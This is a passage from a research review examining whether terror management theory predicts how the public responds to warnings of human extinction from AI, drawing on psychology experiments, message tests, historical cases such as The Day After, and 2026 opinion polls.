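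If this finding is reliable, it is good news for campaigners, because precaution about AI would protect later generations. But in Sætrevik and Sjåstad's American experiment, people who had written about death were slightly less generous to friends and charities. The two results don't directly conflict, since Sætrevik and Sjåstad did not ask about future generations. Still, the contrast makes it risky to rely on the earlier finding until someone repeats it with a large sample.

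Campaigners may not need to remind people of death. A later study by Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni, *The Andrew Carnegie Effect*, found that reflecting on their legacy made people more willing to leave wealth to causes that benefit society instead of thinking only of their families. Someone writing about AI could similarly ask readers what kind of world they want to leave behind.

### Did the theory predict reactions to COVID-19?

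The COVID-19 pandemic reminded much of the world of death, and people could take steps to protect themselves. Terror management theorists count both handwashing and denial as proximal defenses, so they can explain most of the ways people responded. Goldenberg's examples of denial include Boris Johnson, who made a point of shaking hands with COVID patients, and Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro, who compared the virus to seasonal flu. Goldenberg adds that masks later became a distal defense for American liberals, who wore them partly to express respect for science and concern for others, while protests against restrictions expressed other Americans' individualism.

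Pyszczynski and colleagues describe the argument over lockdowns as a conflict between the two kinds of defense. Staying at home kept people alive but took away the jobs and friendships that made their lives meaningful. Precaution about AI would demand much less of most readers, since a government can restrict the training of new models without keeping anyone at home. The exceptions are people whose income or hopes depend on AI.

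The theorists had worked out only part of this explanation in advance. Goldenberg and Arndt's 2008 model allowed for both healthy and unhealthy responses to thoughts of death, but it did not identify who would wear masks and who would protest against them. Pyszczynski and colleagues relied on surveys and news reports published up to June 2020, by which time the political divide was obvious. In January 2020, a theorist could just as easily have expected conservatives to be more cautious, reasoning that a disease from abroad would make them want stronger protection for their country.

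A few researchers did make predictions and test them during the pandemic. Goldenberg describes two experiments in which people first picked out the pronouns in a short text. Some looked for "I", "me" and "my", which was meant to make them think as individuals, and others looked for "we", "us" and "ours", which was meant to make them think as members of a group. In the first experiment, a reminder of death from COVID-19 made people in the "we" group more willing to wash their hands and keep their distance, but not people in the "I" group. In the second, in November 2020, a death reminder made people in the "I" group less willing to be vaccinated, but had no such effect in the "we" group.

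These experiments had 220 and 225 participants. Schindler and colleagues calculated that the combined effect of the pronouns and the death reminder was statistically significant only in the second. Thinking as a group also had different effects, making death reminders helpful in one experiment but only harmless in the other.

Fairlamb, Cinnirella and Iahr (2022), in *The proximal and distal effects of mortality salience on COVID‐19‐related health perceptions*, wrote that there was little direct evidence for the theorists' accounts of the pandemic. They ran two tests of the health model, with 444 and 504 people, which they believe were the most powerful so far. In the first, people who were optimistic about their health rated themselves as less vulnerable to the virus immediately after writing about death, by roughly 0.8 points on a nine-point scale. In the second, a death reminder made optimists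 more interested in masks that protect well, but made pessimists less interested in them and less convinced that masks work.

Optimists reacted with denial in one experiment and with precaution in the other. Fairlamb and colleagues had predicted both, because optimists tend to feel safe and also to believe they can control a danger. This makes it hard to predict what an optimist would do after reading a warning about AI. She might decide the danger won't affect her, or she might support regulation because she expects it to work.

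The statistical evidence is also weaker than one would expect from the sample sizes. Each of the four main predictions concerned a combination of a death reminder, a delay and a personality trait, and the *p*-values were 0.033, 0.033, 0.091 and 0.097. Fairlamb and colleagues calculated that each experiment had a 95 percent chance of detecting even a small effect of this kind. If effects of that size existed, most of the *p*-values should have been below 0.01.

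The pessimists are the greater concern for campaigners. If their reaction is real, a warning can reduce their confidence in the measures it recommends. Many people are pessimistic about whether governments can control AI. Fairlamb and colleagues advise communicators to state clearly that the recommended measure works. They cite general research on frightening messages to support this, so campaigners have reason to follow the advice even if terror management theory is wrong.

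## How do people react to the thought of human extinction?

A teacher who expects to die can still hope that her children will remember her, that her students will use what they learned, and that her country will carry on. If everyone dies, none of this can happen, and she loses any hope of symbolic immortality.

Terror management theory supports two conflicting predictions about extinction warnings. A warning threatens the reader's culture as well as her life, so she may defend that culture more fiercely than if she had thought only about her own death. But if people defend their culture because they take comfort in believing it will outlast them, a reader who thinks it is doomed loses that comfort and may see no point in defending it.

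### Does belief in a soul make extinction easier to accept?

If extinction disturbs people because it would destroy everything through which they hope to live on, it should disturb believers in an immortal soul less. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports five studies in which people read an article predicting the end of humanity. Those who firmly believed in a soul resisted the article less than those who did not. Both groups accepted an unrelated scientific article about equally, so the believers weren't simply more trusting of science.

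In three of the studies, some participants first filled in a questionnaire that made them think about symbolic immortality, and the soul believers among them resisted the article more. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) describes one of these studies, in which other participants thought about their own death or dental pain instead. Soul believers in both these groups accepted the article more readily than those who had thought about symbolic immortality. The results were the same in another study, in which the article put the end of the world 50 to 200 years away, too late to kill anyone the participants knew.

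Researchers can't assign belief in a soul at random, and religious people may accept such an article because their religion already teaches that the world will end. This objection doesn't apply to the questionnaire, because the researchers decided who received it. But one of the studies that used it had only 80 participants. If half of them were firm believers and half of those filled in the questionnaire, the crucial comparison was between two groups of 20. A comparison of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

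If the finding is sound, campaigners should be careful about asking readers what kind of world they want to leave behind. Thinking about a legacy may make people more generous to later generations, as Wade-Benzoni's research suggests, but it may also make religious readers less willing to believe that humans might go extinct.

### Does the thought of extinction reduce worldview defense?

In *Apocalypse Now*, Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025) tested the conflicting predictions more directly. Participants watched an apocalyptic, a destructive or a neutral video, and the researchers combined each video with a manipulation of mortality salience. They measured death-thought accessibility and worldview defense.

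Thoughts of death came to mind most easily for people who had watched the apocalyptic video and received a death reminder, yet these people defended their worldview less. The team reported in a conference poster, *Thoughts of Human Extinction under Mortality Salience Reduce Worldview Defense* (2024), that the destructive video did not have both effects. They concluded that thoughts of extinction, rather than devastation in general, weaken worldview defense by undermining the hope of symbolic immortality.

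If they are right, a warning of extinction should provoke less nationalism than a warning of an ordinary disaster, though some communicators fear the opposite. But the reader would still have death on her mind. Without a worldview to comfort her, she would have to distract herself, deny the danger or try to do something about it.

A death reminder normally has only a small effect on worldview defense, probably around 0.1 standard deviations. If the thought of extinction only removes the comfort that a worldview offers, it can at most cancel that effect. An experiment with three videos, each shown with and without a death reminder, would need about 3,100 people in each of its six groups to reliably detect such a small change. Even a difference of 0.4 standard deviations would require almost 200 people per group, or about 1,200 in total. If a smaller experiment finds a clear decrease, either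 the decrease is larger than this explanation can account for or chance has exaggerated it.

The theory could also have explained the opposite result, an increase in worldview defense. Rihs and colleagues reasoned that extinction threatens human cultures and should therefore have effects similar to those of a death reminder. Their account of the word scores is also questionable. They treat highly accessible thoughts of death as a sign of stronger proximal defenses, but according to the theory those defenses push such thoughts away, which should lower the scores.

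A video about the end of the world might also make people defend their worldview less because a disagreement about their country seems petty by comparison, which has nothing to do with immortality. Researchers could test this by asking participants after each video how much of themselves they expect to live on. If Rihs and colleagues are right, those who lose the most hope of living on should become the least defensive.

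One interaction of this kind can justify running another, larger experiment, but it can't justify advising campaigners. The only similar evidence so far is Treger and colleagues' small first study, in which writing about the end of all human life had no significant effect on worldview defense.

### Do mass dangers bring death to mind?

Both predictions assume that a danger to everyone makes people think about death. Leung et al. tested whether a pandemic does. In their experiments, some participants read that the World Health Organization had discovered a highly contagious flu virus that killed 1 percent of those it infected, and then wrote about catching it. In the first study, they formed no more death-related words on a word-completion task than people who wrote about dental pain. Some of those who read about the virus wrote that they weren't worried because precautions would protect them.

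In the second study, 163 people pressed a key as fast as they could whenever letters on a screen formed a real word. Those who had written about the virus recognized death-related words in 496 milliseconds on average, compared with 546 for those who had written about dental pain (*d* = 0.53). They were also 48 milliseconds faster with positive words such as "kindness" and 46 milliseconds faster with threatening words such as "crisis", although the difference for threatening words was not significant. These similar differences for other words weaken the evidence that the virus had brought death to mind.

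A group that is almost 50 milliseconds faster with every kind of word probably just contains faster or more alert people. Leung et al. also discarded 372 of 535 responses, for reasons such as text copied from the internet or too many errors in the computer tasks. Excluding so many responses can leave groups that differ in ways unrelated to the virus. Neither a questionnaire on death anxiety nor a test of attention to death-related words showed an effect.

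A warning of human extinction is more drastic than a warning about flu, since nobody can hope to be among the 99 percent who recover. But most people have had flu and can imagine dying of it, whereas few have any idea what dying because of AI would be like.

### How bad do people think extinction would be?

Most people say that human extinction would be bad, but few seem to think about the loss of humanity's future unless prompted. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a survey of 183 Americans, 78 percent of whom called extinction bad. Respondents averaged 6.0 on a seven-point scale when asked how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it.

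The researchers then adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers asked these people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, but only extinction makes recovery impossible.

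The table shows how many people thought the death of the last 20 percent made the greater difference. The surveys included 1,251 British and 855 American adults, and each person saw one version of the question.

| Version of the question | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Plain wording with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
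| If humanity survives, it will have a long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

The reminder was only a few sentences about how humanity could recover from a catastrophe that spared some people and go on to have a long future, but it roughly doubled the share in both countries. In a 2019 blog post about the research, Schubert suggests that such judgments are unstable partly because the question is hard and most people have never thought much about it.

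The promise of a far better future had the largest effect. Schubert and colleagues attribute the extra increase to the quality of that future, but this version also said that extinction would mean that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". The simple reminder did not mention culture, so some participants may have reacted to the loss of everything people have made, as terror management theorists would expect.

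The answers to the plain question are harder to reconcile with the theory. If the thought of extinction immediately made people feel that their children, works and country would vanish, more of them should have considered the death of the last 20 percent especially bad. A defender of the theory could correctly reply that a moral judgment doesn't measure fear, particularly unconscious fear. Even so, a warning that only describes billions of deaths may affect most readers much as a warning about any other huge disaster would.

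Campaigners may not notice this because they think about extinction differently. Among people who named reducing the risk of extinction as their most important cause, 24 of 28 said the death of the last 20 percent made the greater difference, even with the plain wording.

People also recognize the loss of all human progress as a reason extinction would be bad when a researcher lists it for them. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rate possible reasons, and this loss was among the three strongest, along with the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying.

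But people who think extinction would be terrible don't necessarily want governments to deal with it first. In 2022, 63 percent of the Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when other Americans ranked eight priorities in 2024, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Denial doesn't explain this well, because the median American in the 2022 survey put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent, and 92 percent thought humanity could do something to reduce it. Respondents thought the chance would have to reach about 30 percent before extinction deserved to come first.

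Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they had some participants first consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered how likely extinction had to be for participants to make preventing it the top priority, from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But it didn't lead them to give preventing extinction more priority over problems such as healthcare and education. In another experiment, the researchers taught people to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. This didn't change their priorities either, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent.

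### What happened after *The Day After*?

In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States and its aftermath in Kansas and Missouri. More than 80 million Americans watched it, according to *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986). Psychiatrists had warned that the film might harm viewers. Both its supporters and its opponents saw it as an argument for a nuclear freeze, a proposed halt to the buildup of nuclear weapons.

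The film caused less distress than many had feared. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), based on telephone interviews with parents the night after the broadcast, found that the film had not been very upsetting overall, although older children were more upset than younger ones. The film also did little to change public opinion about a nuclear freeze. Crossen and colleagues surveyed Americans by telephone before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. They called the results unexpected because many people had predicted a significant shift in attitudes.

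Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought that reports of the opinion polls were misleading about the film's impact. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward, asking, among other things, how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether they thought their own political actions could help prevent it. A poll about policy can miss part of a film's effect, because someone can worry more about war or lose faith in protest without changing their opinion of a nuclear freeze.

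If dramatic reminders of death reliably increased nationalism, an audience this large should have become more hostile to the Soviet Union and less willing to freeze the American arsenal. The surveys found only a small overall change and no sign of this shift, though opposite reactions among viewers may have canceled out. The surveys also had no comparison group from a country where the film wasn't shown, and weeks of publicity may have influenced people before they saw it.

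The film is an imperfect guide to AI warnings for two other reasons. Some of its characters survive, so it doesn't show human extinction. Americans had also lived with nuclear weapons for almost 40 years, and many already had firm opinions about them, whereas an AI warning may describe a danger readers have hardly considered.

### Which beliefs about the end of the world go with wanting to prevent it?

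Many people have beliefs about how the world will end before they read any warning about AI. The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues studied these beliefs in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026). After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they ran a preregistered survey of 1,409 Americans from six groups: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people.

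Participants answered questions about one of five types of risk, chosen at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (which included AI and disinformation). They rated how severe the risks were, how much of the potential harm they would tolerate, and their support for extreme action to address them. The table combines results from Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) and *Apocalypse now?*, an article from UC Irvine, Billet's university.

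| Belief about the end of the world | Views that go with it |
|---|---|
| It is near | The risks are more severe; more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | The risks are more severe; more support for extreme action |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| One's own actions can influence it | More support for extreme action |
| It will ultimately be good | More tolerance of the risks, but also more support for extreme action |

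In this survey, people who expected the world to end soon wanted more done, though campaigners might worry that such people will give up. The relationship partly follows from the questions, since anyone who thinks AI will soon end the world will naturally call it a severe risk. Still, someone could consider the danger severe and think action pointless, but respondents usually didn't.

The findings also help explain how religious believers react, which terror management theory could not predict. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were the most likely to expect a divinely caused end, and people who expected this were less willing to support extreme measures. People who believed in a soul accepted a prediction of humanity's end more readily in Lifshin and colleagues' studies, but they may not therefore try to prevent it. Still, most participants in every religious group agreed that humans play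 a part in the species' fate. A warning that attributes the danger from AI to human decisions could appeal to that belief without requiring anyone to give up a prophecy.

Billet and colleagues could not explain why people who expected a good outcome supported extreme action, but the measure itself may be the reason. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) lists the extreme actions as spending 10 percent of the country's GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. Someone who looks forward to a new world may like the idea of overthrowing the old one regardless of the danger. The measure is also a poor guide to support for precaution, because people who want strict AI safety rules may reject all three actions.

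People also use the phrase "end of the world" to mean things other than extinction. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explains that some mean the death of all humans, while others mean the collapse of civilization or its transformation into a utopia. This may be why 29 percent of participants expected the world to end in their lifetime, while the median American in Coleman and colleagues' study gave extinction only a 5 percent chance within a century.

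The survey can't show whether these beliefs cause people's reactions to global risks. Its estimates for AI are also imprecise, because only around 280 participants answered questions about technological risks. A researcher could ask people about their beliefs and, some weeks later, show a random half of them a warning about extinction from AI. If the warning increased support for regulation among those who blame humans for the end of the world but not among those who expect God to bring it about, that would be much better evidence that the beliefs affect people's reactions.

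## What have experiments with AI extinction messages found?

Campaigners who want the public to worry about AI disagree about whether to mention extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case against it. Drawing partly on terror management theory, they argue that most people will dismiss such warnings, and they recommend talking about jobs and children instead. But their test of messages could not show whether anyone reacted defensively. In the experiments that come closest to showing whether people do, those who read about catastrophic dangers from AI took those dangers more seriously.

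### The argument that people will dismiss the warning

According to Trippenbach and colleagues, when people think about death, they protect their self-esteem and worldview, and so play down, avoid or reject information about death. The researchers apply this to "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book about AI. They expect that the phrase will catch people's attention but that most people will then dismiss it. In a footnote, they suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message, and that people who already campaign on AI risk are unusual.

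Terror management theory doesn't imply this, because it also predicts that some readers will become more cautious. The studies that Trippenbach and colleagues cite don't show it either. Their paper cites Rosenblatt and colleagues' experiments with the Tucson judges and with students as evidence that people reject information about death, but those participants received no information about death to reject.

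Trippenbach and colleagues support their claim that the theory applies to advertising by citing *How mortality salience hurts brands with different personalities* (Landgraf, Stamatogiannakis and Yang, 2024). After the September 11 attacks, consumers' opinions of brands with an "exciting" image fell, while their opinions of other brands did not. A death reminder had the same effect in experiments, apparently because it made people want to avoid change, which they associate with exciting brands. This is not evidence that people reject warnings. If it applies to AI at all, it suggests the opposite of what Trippenbach and colleagues conclude, since people who want to avoid change have a reason to slow AI down.

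An, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) interviewed 17 patients for *Death talk and relief of death-related distress in patients with advanced cancer*. The patients said that they and their families avoided talking about death, often to spare each other distress. But the patients were taking part in a trial of a therapy that encourages such conversations, and they felt that it helped. Their situation also has little in common with reading a headline about AI.

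Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that their use of the theory is "inferential" and that they have no direct experimental evidence from AI. That description is fair, but it conflicts with their earlier statement that the theory "shows us" how most people will react.

Their other two reasons don't involve fear of death. People underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself seems unrealistic. People also engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Either tendency could make an extinction warning ineffective even if terror management theory were false.

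### The test of 18 messages

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

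Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, and participants more often rejected those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk had the lowest average. It ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says that it came last in every group.

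This method can only rank messages against each other. Suppose 20 percent of people would sign a petition without reading anything, 26 percent after reading about extinction, and 30 percent after reading about any of the other themes. The extinction message would rank last even though it had worked. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a control group that read no message, so they could not tell whether the extinction message worked.

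Participants may also have ranked extinction last because they didn't believe it. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, the study of American attitudes that Hedrih described, found that most people disagreed with the most pessimistic views of AI. People who think a message is false have little reason to contact a politician about it, even if they read it calmly.

The order of the themes is evidence against an explanation based on fear of death. Weapons of mass destruction bring death to mind at least as vividly as rogue AI does, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality. In focus groups on the children theme, participants repeatedly mentioned two teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. If reminders of death put people off, both themes should have done worse.

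Trippenbach and colleagues' data on Google searches have the same implication. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, with a peak in May 2023, when AI scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher after news of suicides linked to AI, so people were eager to read about death when a case was recent and real. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that any parent can imagine losing a child this way. They are probably right, but in that case personal relevance is enough to explain the difference, without terror management theory.

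The researchers did not measure thoughts of death, and everyone chose among the messages without a planned delay, so the test can't distinguish between proximal and distal defenses. For a campaigner with one sentence to win a signature, the results still indicate that jobs are probably a better subject than extinction. But in focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs and rarely saw the danger as political, because they thought retraining was up to them.

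### Headlines about catastrophe

Much better evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three preregistered experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about present harms such as biased decisions, and a third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

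Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi wanted to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would look significant by chance alone, so the last column gives *p*-values adjusted for the number of tests.

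| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
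| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Ratings on such scales often have a standard deviation of about 1.2, which would make the effect roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which did not reappear in the larger third one.

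If most readers responded to such headlines with denial, the values in the first three rows should be negative. Participants read the headlines and gave their ratings in the same survey, when denial should be strongest according to the theory. The effect is small but positive, and more than twice the 0.08 estimated for worldview defense from the best replications.

Some kinds of denial could have gone undetected. A reader can accept that AI is capable of killing everyone and still tell herself that it won't happen in her lifetime. Answers to the question about the next ten years would show this, and Hoes and Gilardi plot them, but they give no estimate in the text of whether the existential headlines changed them. Some participants may also have repeated what they had just read without believing it. An average increase is also compatible with denial among a minority, such as committed techno-optimists.

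It is also unclear whether the headlines made people more cautious. In some of the experiments, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development and whether they supported various AI policies, but the article's main text doesn't report the answers. The data are public, so another researcher could check whether the headlines raised or lowered support for precaution and whether liberals and conservatives reacted differently. That analysis would cost almost nothing and would be more informative about AI warnings than another experiment on patriotic essays.

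Hoes and Gilardi agree with Trippenbach and colleagues on one point: participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than present harms, and less likely to cause it, though they rated the potential impact of both about equally. This fits the idea that extinction messages rank low because people find extinction improbable.

The finding on distraction has persuaded at least some observers. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year before the article appeared. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that the experiments measured individuals' opinions and that talk of extinction could still divert funding or regulators' attention.

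A commenter on the LessWrong post asks whether talk of present harms reduces concern about extinction, a question that matters more for campaigners. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed to protect jobs and children will also reduce catastrophic risks, for instance through independent audits and safety tests before release. They admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots. Lawmakers would be more likely to stop there if worrying about chatbots made voters think less about extinction.

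### Two smaller studies from 2026

*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* reports an experiment with 170 Americans, conducted soon after the launch of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other. Participants read a short article about either such networks or ordinary uses of AI that serve people. Those who read about the networks saw AI as more of an existential threat and felt more anxious about it. The increase came mostly from heavy AI users.

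This result is at most weak evidence against the prediction that techno-optimists respond to a threat with more faith in technology, because heavy users of AI may not be techno-optimists. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a group they call Tech-Positive Urbanites, who would trust AI to manage their money or mentor their children but worry about their jobs far more than the average person does. The experiment was also small. With about 85 people per group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.43 standard deviations or more, and a difference between heavy and light users would have to be much larger to be detected. The article described machines talking to each other and left readers to draw their own conclusions, so it was not an extinction warning.

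*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) tested almost exactly the message that Trippenbach and colleagues expected people to dismiss. In March 2026, people at Harvard University attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eighty-nine of them completed the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

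These people chose to attend an event about extinction, so they were unlikely to avoid the topic, and anyone who left early in disgust would not have completed the second survey. The study had no comparison group. The attendees also heard arguments at length, whereas most people see a headline. Still, the result shows that newcomers who are willing to listen can come away from an evening on human extinction more worried.

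Research aimed directly at defensiveness has barely begun. In the conference poster *Existential Anxiety and Psychological Defense Mechanisms in the AI Era*, Zhou (2026) proposes that people with more existential anxiety about AI rely more on repression and denial, but the abstract gives this only as a hypothesis. Comparing anxious and calm people also can't show whether a warning causes denial.

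### Has the public ignored extinction warnings?

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement, and they saw no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. But YouGov had found in 2025 that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race had risen since March.

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon's post on X drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention to AI risk that grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

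That much attention is hard to reconcile with the claim that people can't engage with the subject. But Trippenbach and colleagues expected a bold warning to attract attention before people dismissed it, so polls test their prediction better than page views do.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on September 30, 2026, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

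There was no obvious turn toward nationalism either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of respondents said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

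These polls show that many Americans favored precaution after weeks of extinction warnings, but they don't show that the warnings were the reason. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks Coxon's post spread so far because security incidents and scientific breakthroughs earlier in the year had already raised the stakes. In August, before the resignation, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that young adults were growing more concerned and that job losses were a major worry. The surge also seems to have had little effect on answers to at least one question. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

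A widening political gap looks more like what terror management theory would predict. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Perhaps the warnings led each side to defend its own worldview. But conservatives' concern barely changed, whereas a backlash would have reduced it, and people often take their opinions from politicians they trust. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that he had no concerns about extinction. Trump's broader opposition to slowing AI might explain part of the gap, though this one statement can't explain a gap that opened over three years.

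Concern also doesn't guarantee that people will act. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Voters who expected extinction were only slightly more likely to do so, at about 7 percent compared with about 5 percent of the rest, based on the published figures.

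People who push thoughts of death away might answer like this, but so might people who think their vote can't affect AI, who are struggling to pay the rent, or who chose "likely" without much thought. The poll also predates the September surge. In November, the Center for AI Safety reported in a headline in its *AI Safety Newsletter* that the midterm elections had favored candidates who backed AI regulation. But the Center campaigns on the issue, and voters had many other reasons for their choices.

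### What would an adequate test look like?

To test the whole inference, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive an extinction warning, an equally grave message that doesn't involve death, or an ordinary reminder of death that doesn't involve AI. In the design shown in the table, everyone reads an article of the same length about AI and then answers two open questions, so that the act of writing doesn't itself cause differences between groups.

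| Group | Article | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody can control advanced AI, and it kills everyone | The danger in the article |
| Takeover without death | Nobody can control advanced AI, and it makes every important decision forever, though people stay alive and healthy | The danger in the article |
| Own death | How engineers train AI systems | The participant's own death |
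| Neutral | How engineers train AI systems | Watching television |

The first two articles describe a permanent loss of control, and should give the same odds and quote the same experts. Before the experiment, a separate group would rate them for credibility and seriousness, and the researchers would rewrite them until the ratings matched. Otherwise, a weaker response to the extinction article might only mean that people found it less believable.

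Some weeks earlier, participants would answer questions about their nationalism, techno-optimism, religion and concern for the environment, and about what they think these values imply for AI. Researchers can take some of the questions from existing surveys. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people answer on seven-point scales whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, whether it requires regulation, and whether their country should work with others on global problems even if that means giving up some sovereignty. The researchers would then register which groups they expect to move, and in which direction.

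A random half of each group would answer the main questions immediately, and the other half after about ten minutes of an unrelated task. Both timings are necessary because of the timing mismatch that *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* criticizes. The same participants can't answer at both times, because answering questions about AI the first time would remind them of the article.

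Everyone would also complete the usual word puzzles, half of them before the main questions and half after, in case the puzzles themselves affect the answers. The main questions would cover:

- the probability of extinction, and whether it could happen within the participant's lifetime
- support for regulating, slowing or halting AI, along with a chance to sign a real petition
- the importance of beating China at AI, and support for a joint slowdown
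- the belief that technology will solve humanity's problems
- ratings of a patriotic and a critical essay that don't mention AI.

The essays matter because any question about AI may bring conscious thoughts of death back.

Techno-optimists might support regulation less after reading the extinction article than after reading the takeover article, and less after writing about their own death than after writing about television. If the puzzles also show more thoughts of death in the groups with lower support, that would be good evidence for the theory. If both AI articles reduce support equally, something other than death is responsible, perhaps the loss of control or annoyance at alarmism. Rihs and colleagues' findings suggest another possibility, that writing about one's own death makes people defend their country while the extinction article does not.

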